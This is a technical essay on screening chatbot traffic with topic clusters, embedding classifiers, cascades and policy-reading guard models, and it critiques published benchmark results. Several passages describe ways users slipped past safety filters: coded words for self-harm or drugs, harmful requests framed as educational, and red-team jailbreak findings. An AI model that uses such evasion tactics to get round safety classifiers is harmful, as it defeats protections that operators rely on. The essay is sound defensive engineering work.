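Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note on its original announcement, *Clio* (2024). By then it had run studies for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, each on about 250,000 conversations. The advice it wrote for them, in *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), is notably cautious about clusters:

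- Names often exaggerate harm. Ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", partly because the naming prompt favours clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour.
- Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster's size is a poor measure of how common something is. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using clusters to see what each category contains.
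- About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each one goes into a single cluster.

BERTopic can support a similar audit. Prakash suggests first applying existing moderation labels to the clusters, then having safety experts label a random sample from each. Prakash also proposes measuring what share of the highest-ranked clusters are real safety problems, but gives no results for this. An operator who already has a filter can usefully compare the experts' labels with the filter's decisions in each cluster.

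### Signs of drift

Traffic changes after launch (drift) as new subjects appear and people find new words for old ones. One Ash user made a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier missed it. The chatbot interpreted it correctly because its context included the earlier explanation.

A growing outlier group is the most obvious sign that traffic no longer resembles the corpus, but small changes mean little. If 25% of messages are normally outliers and the operator checks 2,000 a week, chance alone could easily raise the share to 27%, but almost certainly not to 30%.

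The operator should measure the baseline share of unassigned messages soon after launch, using newly screened messages, because HDBSCAN may leave a different share of them unassigned than it did in the corpus. With a nearest-centroid model, the operator can instead track the share of messages below the similarity threshold for unfamiliar texts.

Prakash also recommends watching each cluster's share of total traffic, and treats a spike in a privacy cluster as a spike in privacy leaks. That goes too far, because the cluster is based on subject matter, and news of a large data breach would also send many people to a chatbot with innocent questions about privacy. The spike is a good reason to label a fresh sample from the cluster, whose violation rate may have fallen.

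Some drift doesn't show up in these numbers. If drug dealers start using pastry names for drugs, their messages may join a permitted cluster about baking without changing its size much. Reviewers have a chance of finding these messages only if they regularly label allowed messages, including those in clusters that once looked harmless.

### Refitting and the blocklist

Eventually the operator has to refit the model on newer texts, which should include the messages that the old filter blocked. If the operator has stored only the allowed messages, the forbidden subjects will be missing or rare, and their clusters may not form.

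Refitting also changes the topic numbers, because BERTopic ranks topics by size again after each fit. Suppose topic 12 is about weapon building and the blocklist contains "12". By the next fit, sourdough questions have become more common and are now topic 12, while weapon building is topic 15. A filter with the old blocklist would then block questions about sourdough and allow questions about building weapons. BERTopic records how topic numbers change when topics merge within a fitted model, but not how they change from one fit to the next.

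A safer blocklist identifies each blocked cluster by its contents. The operator stores a labelled sample of the cluster's texts, runs it through the new model and checks which topics the texts are assigned to. If 240 of 300 are assigned to topic 15 and the rest are scattered, topic 15 is probably the successor. But it may also contain hundreds of permitted texts, so the operator needs to re-estimate its violation rate before blocking it.

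The blocklist works only with the model it was written for, so the two should share a version number. The record for each version should also include the encoder, thresholds, random seed, corpus dates and software versions. Software versions matter because BERTopic's behavior can change between releases. According to its release notes, version 0.17.1 changed how models merge and corrected a faulty comparison in the function that updates topics.

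Before switching over, the operator can run the old and new filters on the same traffic. If they disagree on 400 of 50,000 messages, labelling those 400 is enough to learn which filter makes fewer errors on that traffic, because their other decisions are identical. Keeping the old version lets the operator go back quickly if something goes wrong.

### Adding topics without a full refit

BERTopic can also add new topics to an existing model. The operator fits a second model on recent texts and combines the two with `merge_models`. Grootendorst explains that the first model serves as the baseline. A topic from the second model joins a baseline topic if their embeddings are similar enough, and otherwise becomes a new topic. Both models must use the same encoder. Grootendorst suggests checking for new topics monthly, weekly or even daily if there is enough data.

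Merging new topics into the existing model suits a filter better than a full refit because the baseline topics stay as they are and the new ones go at the end of the list, so the operator has to review only the additions. But a new topic that resembles a blocked one joins it without a separate review. If a proposed gun law prompts thousands of questions, those questions could end up in the blocked weapons topic.

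Merging can also miss subjects that build up slowly. With a minimum cluster size of 10, a scam that appears in six messages a month never forms a cluster in a monthly model, so there is nothing to merge. A full refit on a year of traffic would include 72 of these messages. An operator who merges every month should still refit on the whole period occasionally.

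## Adding labels, classifiers and written policies

BERTopic forms its clusters without information about the policy, so the most useful fixes add that information. The table lists these fixes in order of how much they add to the cost of screening a message.

| Repair | What it needs | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the encoder on safety labels | Thousands of labelled texts | Some overlap between permitted and forbidden texts on one subject | Violations unlike the labelled ones |
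| Train a classifier on the embeddings | Thousands of labelled texts | Cases where distance to a centroid is a poor guide | The same, plus any distinction the encoder has lost |
| Use a model that takes the context or the written rules as input | A larger model, run on every message | Rules about intent and manner | Misapplied rules, higher cost |

### Retraining the encoder on safety labels

A general-purpose encoder gives similar embeddings to a question about finding a hidden tracker and a question about hiding one. Retraining it on labelled texts can move them apart. Qiu and Li did this in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, in three steps:

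1. They retrained the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 on about 16,000 pairs of texts. A pair counted as similar if both texts were harmful or both were benign, and as dissimilar if one was harmful and the other benign.
2. They ran k-means separately on the harmful and the benign texts, with 4 to 12 clusters for each, and kept the centroids as prototypes.
3. They chose a threshold on a validation set.

Training reduces a loss that compares every similar pair in a batch with every dissimilar pair. The loss is large when a dissimilar pair has a higher cosine similarity than a similar one. If two harmful texts score 0.4, while a harmful and a benign text score 0.7, training raises the first score and lowers the second. The texts' subjects play no part in this, so ideally a request to hide a tracker ends up closer to a request for a forged prescription than to a question about finding a tracker.

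To score a new text, the detector measures the cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype, *d*<sub>*h*</sub>, and to the nearest benign one, *d*<sub>*b*</sub>:

score = exp(-*d*<sub>*h*</sub>/*T*) / (exp(-*d*<sub>*h*</sub>/*T*) + exp(-*d*<sub>*b*</sub>/*T*))

The setting *T* controls how sharply the score responds to the difference between the distances. If *d*<sub>*h*</sub> is 0.2 and *d*<sub>*b*</sub> is 0.5, the score is 0.95 when *T* is 0.1 but only 0.57 when *T* is 1. Because the rule uses both kinds of prototype, it avoids the main weakness of a single safe average. But the score depends only on the difference between the two distances, so a text equally far from both kinds of prototype gets 0.5, however unfamiliar it is.

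Retraining raised the detector's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points on the four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy gain (points) | Violations missed | Permitted texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (single prompts) | 14.8 | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| WildJailbreak (prompts written like attacks) | 16.5 | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| TomGibbs (multi-turn attacks, given as one prompt) | 18.0 | 9.9% | 11.0% |
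| BeaverTails (questions with answers) | 9.1 | 23.1% | 15.1% |

The WildJailbreak result is encouraging because the permitted prompts in that dataset imitate the form of attacks. BeaverTails is much harder because its labels depend on the answer. The same question can appear in both a safe and an unsafe text, so the encoder has to separate texts that share a subject. Even the 23.1% may be too favorable, because answers to the same question may be in both the training and the test data. Qiu and Li kept related texts together when they split TomGibbs but describe no such step for BeaverTails.

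A linear classifier on the same retrained encoder missed fewer violations than the prototypes on all four benchmarks. It missed 18.6% on BeaverTails and 1.2% on TomGibbs. The prototypes need fewer labels, but only because they don't use the classifier's separate training set, which had 36,000 texts on three of the benchmarks. The paper doesn't show how well the classifier would do with fewer labels.

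Giving the classifier the distances to the harmful clusters as extra inputs changed its accuracy by less than 0.3 points on WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and BeaverTails, so an operator who already has such a classifier would probably gain little by adding cluster information. Making the harmful clusters more distinct from one another made detection worse, so distinct clusters are not evidence of a good filter. Qiu and Li measured distinctness with the silhouette score, which runs from -1 to 1. On WildGuardMix, further training raised the score among harmful clusters from 0.22 to 0.89, but the score for harmful against benign texts fell from 0.91 to 0.47, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.961.

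Scoring everything the user had written so far, instead of only the latest message, improved results in conversations. On TomGibbs, it cut the share of harmful conversations missed from 6.3% to 4.2%, and the share of permitted ones blocked from 51% to 22%. The remaining false alarms all came from the 160 conversations that used harmful vocabulary for a harmless purpose. The detector flagged 45% of these and none of the 168 entirely innocent conversations, so the retrained encoder was still reacting to vocabulary.

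In the same test, whether prototypes or the classifier did better depended on which saved version of the encoder was used. With one version, prototypes had an accuracy of 89% against the classifier's 63%, but the classifier was flagging every conversation, at a threshold chosen for complete prompts. With the earliest version, both methods flagged everything. With a later one, the classifier was ahead, at 88% to 83%.

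The prototype detector also performed much worse on benchmarks it had not been tuned on. Across 12 such transfers, it missed 26% of violations and blocked 33% of permitted texts on average, while the classifier missed 17% and blocked 47%. Qiu and Li call the prototypes more robust because their average accuracy was 1.6 points higher, but the average AUROCs were almost identical (0.769 and 0.764), so much of the difference probably comes from the thresholds. Average accuracy was 68% for the prototypes and 66% for the classifier without the two transfers between benchmarks that share some prompts. An operator will probably need to label texts from its own service, because a detector tuned on public data may do badly there.

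### Training a classifier on the embeddings

A classifier can also work with an unmodified encoder. It learns a weight for each number in the embedding, so it can use a small but consistent difference that hardly affects overall distance. Its first training data can be the texts that reviewers labelled to estimate violation rates.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) combines a classifier with a retrained encoder. The system has 67 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and reached an F1 of 0.89 on AEGIS, a set of labelled chatbot exchanges. WildGuard, a language model about a hundred times as large, got the same score. Zheng and colleagues treated safety purely as text classification, giving topic classification as an example. They avoided encoders trained to detect contradictions because contradictory statements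 usually share a topic. That makes sense for sorting by topic, but a policy may allow one instruction and prohibit another that contradicts it.

A classifier that scores well on one test set can do badly on another. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to detect jailbreaks. It missed only 4% of them on JailbreakHub but 81% on ToxicChat. The good result may be partly due to test prompts that were also in the training data, since the largest part of that data came from the same 2024 research project as JailbreakHub. In one comparison in the paper, training a classifier brought only a small improvement over looking up the single nearest stored example. Using the same embeddings, a neural network missed 13% of jailbreaks and blocked 2.4% of other prompts, while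 the lookup missed 12% and blocked 3.1%.

A recent system of this kind is Reflex-Guard, which Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, designed to run locally and quickly. It first decodes any text hidden in a common encoding, then embeds the prompt with a small encoder and passes the embedding to a classifier. The researchers tried seven classifiers at a threshold of 0.25:

| Classifier | Violations missed | Precision | Median time per prompt |
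|---|---|---|---|
| HistGradientBoosting | 4.1% | 95.2% | 53 ms |
| LightGBM | 4.2% | 95.1% | 42 ms |
| Random forest | 4.8% | 93.0% | 182 ms |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% | 93.6% | 41 ms |
| XGBoost | 5.7% | 94.0% | 66 ms |
| AdaBoost | 7.5% | 92.8% | 100 ms |
| Five nearest examples | 14.0% | 96.3% | 72 ms |

Computing the embedding takes most of the time, and a topic filter has to do that anyway. Ahmed and colleagues report that Reflex-Guard is several times faster than language-model filters, but they took the rival systems' figures from earlier papers instead of running those systems on the same hardware.

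At a threshold of 0.25, the best classifier missed all 60 attacks that put a harmful request inside an innocent-looking frame, such as a research or teaching scenario. Ahmed and colleagues say that lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 without blocking any of the 2,000 permitted test prompts, because none of those scored above 0.027. The claim that no permitted prompts were blocked can't be right, because a precision of 95.2% at the much higher threshold of 0.25 implies more than 100 false alarms in the same test.

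They also suggest using the lower threshold only when a prompt contains signs of such framing, such as "for educational purposes". This would apply the strictest screening to real teachers and researchers, and the study doesn't separately test how many of them it would block.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the embeddings capture a prompt's intent and not just its keywords, but their experiment doesn't establish this. All the permitted prompts came from one collection of general instructions and all the harmful ones from collections of attacks, so the classifier could do well by recognising subjects or styles typical of attacks. Reflex-Guard's logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.984, while the linear classifiers in Kadadekar's study of matched responses reached at most 0.843 on the human-labelled data. The two studies differ in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if much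 of the signal in Reflex-Guard's test came from subject matter.

### Comparing the request with its context

A larger model can use information that an embedding of the request alone doesn't contain. Chua and colleagues' off-topic guardrail takes both the user's message and the system prompt, in which the developer describes the chatbot's task. Its most accurate version is a cross-encoder, which processes the two texts together instead of embedding them separately.

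After training on examples written by GPT-4o, the cross-encoder had a precision and recall of 0.99, compared with a recall of 0.42 for plain cosine similarity. Without the extra training, the same cross-encoder had a precision of only 0.53, so joint processing wasn't enough by itself. The cross-encoder takes about 31 milliseconds per pair on a modest graphics card. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used these guardrails internally since September 2024.

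The near-perfect scores come from a test set that GPT-4o also wrote, so they are probably too high for real users. Chua and colleagues also tested the guardrail on harmful prompts, and one version caught 99% of a standard set. But they paired each prompt with a randomly chosen system prompt, so nearly every harmful request was off-topic. The guardrail can easily catch a request to a tax chatbot for a bomb recipe. But a request to a health chatbot for opioids without a prescription is on-topic, and the test doesn't measure how well the guardrail catches requests like that.

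Recognizing some violations also requires specialist knowledge. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so a question about obscuring large haircuts is about deceiving investors or lenders. An encoder that doesn't capture the financial meaning might place the question among questions about hair. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to catch such requests in finance, medicine and law. To make the training data, they collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them.

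On the test prompts, ExpGuard had an F1 of 93.3%, against 84.4% for WildGuard, the next best. Three widely used moderation tools (Detoxify, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service) scored 0.5% or less. Without the specialist examples, ExpGuard's F1 fell to 85.3%, so most of its lead comes from them.

The test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, which favours ExpGuard. Three language models assigned the labels, and people with professional experience checked only the financial ones. Some labels are debatable. For example, the paper lists a prompt about arbitrage betting (covering every outcome at different bookmakers to lock in a profit) as harmful, although it acknowledges that this isn't always illegal. A bank that adopted the model would also adopt those judgements, because ExpGuard has 13 fixed harm categories and doesn't take the bank's own policy as input.

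### Applying written rules

Other guards do take the operator's policy as input. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for such guards, lists GPT-OSS-Safeguard, DynaGuard and several others. In principle, the operator can change a rule by editing a sentence, without adding labels or refitting clusters. In the evidence so far, however, models often apply the rules badly.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models that accept ordinary text but return a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. One test used pairs of Reddit comments in which one comment broke a rule of its community. Given all the community's rules, the better model, Jev, chose the correct outcome (the right rule or "no rules broken") for 48.4% of comments. Always answering "no rules broken" would have scored 50%. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, scored only a little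 higher, 57.7%, with the surrounding discussion included.

A filter only has to block or allow a comment, which is easier than naming the exact rule it breaks. But Jev also flagged 39% of the compliant comments as breaking a rule.

Past decisions helped more than the rules did. In a second test, Jev had to apply Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies to 3,302 sentences. The researchers supplied the written policies, the five most similar sentences from a labelled collection with their decisions, or both. They don't report the share of permitted sentences flagged, but it follows from their other figures:

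| Information supplied | Violations flagged | Permitted sentences flagged | Exact outcome correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policies | 98% | about 68% | 29% |
| Written policies and past decisions | 97% | about 52% | 52% |
| Past decisions, without policies or their names | 93% | about 30% | 53% |

With only the written policies, Jev flagged nearly everything. Adding five past decisions reduced the false alarms considerably. Dropping the policies and keeping the decisions reduced them further, but Jev then missed a few more violations. These past decisions came from the same dataset as the test sentences, so a real service might gain less. On the Reddit test set, adding past decisions to the rules raised the share of correct outcomes by 5.2 percentage points. The second model in the study, Laya, was worse at choosing the exact outcome in both tests and benefited less consistently from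 past decisions.

This helps an operator who already stores embeddings, because Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the similar sentences by cosine similarity. Labelled examples that make a mediocre filter on their own can still give a stronger model useful precedents.

A guard can also produce the right verdict without using the right rule. *LPG* (2026) tests for this by deleting only the rule that a text breaks, which makes the text permitted. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply supplied policies, correctly changed its verdict to safe in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. When the researchers removed the whole policy, all three models called almost everything safe. DynaGuard evidently responds to the presence of a policy, but often not to the rule that the text breaks. An operator can run the same check by deleting one rule at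 a time and screening the texts that broke it.

Training on one set of policies may not help much with others. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding PolicyGuardBench's training policies raised a small guard's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but that gains on two other benchmarks were much smaller.

Vague policies are part of the problem. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a separate policy document for each category of harm. A language model processes the full document for every conversation. The harassment document runs to more than 300 lines, and each rule is meant to settle a borderline case. This detail makes the policy far more precise, but each decision takes more computation.

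### Training classifiers from written rules

Instead of processing a long policy every time, a developer can use it once to generate training examples for a classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) does this with a policy that defines both what to block and what to preserve, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. The developers use it to create permitted examples that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. Ordinary attack collections lack these matched pairs, so training on them directly addresses the main weakness of topic filters.

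Anthropic's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has the most detailed published results for classifiers trained this way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced two classifiers, one that checked only the user's prompt and one that checked only the response, with a single classifier that assesses the response in the context of the conversation. A reply about mixing "food flavourings" may look harmless without the earlier message in which the user asked for that phrase as code for something else. In red-teaming, serious vulnerabilities fell from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000. The rate per query fell by about half, although two is a very small number to judge from.

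The final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no red-teamer found one method that got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The final version may still be breakable, since expert testers with automated tools did find such methods against an intermediate version.

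The 0.05% figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false-positive rate, and there is no recall figure for ordinary traffic. The classifiers also cover a narrow and unusually well-studied policy. A company with rules on harassment or financial advice can't assume it would get similar results from a few pages of policy and examples generated over a weekend.

### Using the topic filter as a first stage

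Running a strong check on every message can be expensive. A common solution is a cascade, in which a cheap first stage decides which messages the stronger check receives. If the first stage costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per message, the second costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and a share *e* of messages goes on to the second stage, the average cost per message is:

cost = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* × *c*<sub>2</sub>

In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If *c*<sub>2</sub> is 1, the average compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, because a false alarm there only triggers one extra check.

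*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. A detector that reuses the chatbot's internal calculations takes little compute and decides the clear cases. Messages that score between the thresholds go to a language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more messages to the language model, which increases the compute needed.

A topic filter can also be the first stage. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day in the same proportions as the earlier 20,000-prompt example, so 30,000 are violations. Topic assignment costs 2 cents per thousand messages, and the stronger check costs $1. The check catches 90% of the violations it receives. It wrongly blocks 5% of the permitted messages in the three risky clusters (weapon building, hacking and medicines) and 1% elsewhere. These prices and error rates are invented.

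| Design | Violations blocked | Recall | Permitted messages blocked | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the three clusters outright | 19,500 | 65% | 95,500 | $20 |
| Check the three clusters | 17,550 | 58.5% | 4,775 | $135 |
| Check the three clusters and the outliers | 22,950 | 76.5% | 7,215 | $385 |
| Check everything, without a topic filter | 27,000 | 90% | 13,520 | $1,000 |

Checking messages in the three clusters instead of blocking them all costs $115 a day and releases more than 90,000 permitted messages, but it also lets through 1,950 violations that blocking would have stopped. Checking the outliers as well catches another 5,400 violations at about 5 cents each, and checking all the remaining messages catches 4,050 more at about 15 cents each.

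At these prices, an operator worried about serious harm should probably check every message. The cascade makes more sense when a person does the stronger check. If human review costs 50 cents a message, reviewing all the traffic would cost $500,000 a day, while reviewing only the three clusters would cost $57,500.

In such a system, letting the topic filter block messages by itself is rarely worthwhile. The best candidate for automatic blocking is the weapon-building cluster, where 70% of messages are violations. Blocking the whole cluster would save 15,000 checks, or $15, a day, but it would block all 4,500 of the cluster's permitted messages instead of about 225.

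Reviewers can also use topics to decide which messages to read first. A reviewer who has time for 300 messages would find about 210 violations in the weapon-building cluster, but only about nine in a random sample of all traffic. The topic can also determine which part of a long policy the second model receives. A message about medicines would go with the rules on medicines, which keeps the input short, but a message assigned to the wrong topic would go with the wrong rules.

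Instead of blocking doubtful messages at the second stage, an operator could send them to a model with instructions to leave out practical detail. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5. It argues in the model's system card that choosing only between answering and refusing works poorly for biology and cybersecurity, because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one isn't. It therefore trained the model to be as helpful as the policy allows, and reports better safety on such requests than with a model trained to refuse.

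No second stage can recover a violation it never receives. The recall of the whole cascade is the product of two shares:

recall = share of violations passed to the second stage × share of those that the second stage blocks

In the example, the three clusters and the outliers contain 25,500 of the 30,000 violations, or 85%. The second stage blocks 90% of those, or 76.5% of all violations. Even a perfect second stage would block only 85%, because the other 4,500 violations are scattered through the ordinary clusters and never reach it. The imperfect second stage blocks more than that when it checks everything.

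A better first stage would help more. If a classifier on the same embeddings could pick out 10% of the traffic that contained 95% of the violations, the cascade would reach a recall of 85.5% for about $120 a day. Reflex-Guard's test results suggest this is possible, but the 81% miss rate on ToxicChat suggests it may not hold on a service's own traffic. The topic filter is a reasonable substitute until the operator has enough labels to train and test such a classifier.

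Either way, the operator should send a small random share of the remaining messages to the second stage. Checking 1% of the ordinary clusters would cost about $6 a day in the example. It would catch only about 40 of the 4,500 missed violations, but the operator could see from those 40 which kinds of violation the first stage misses.
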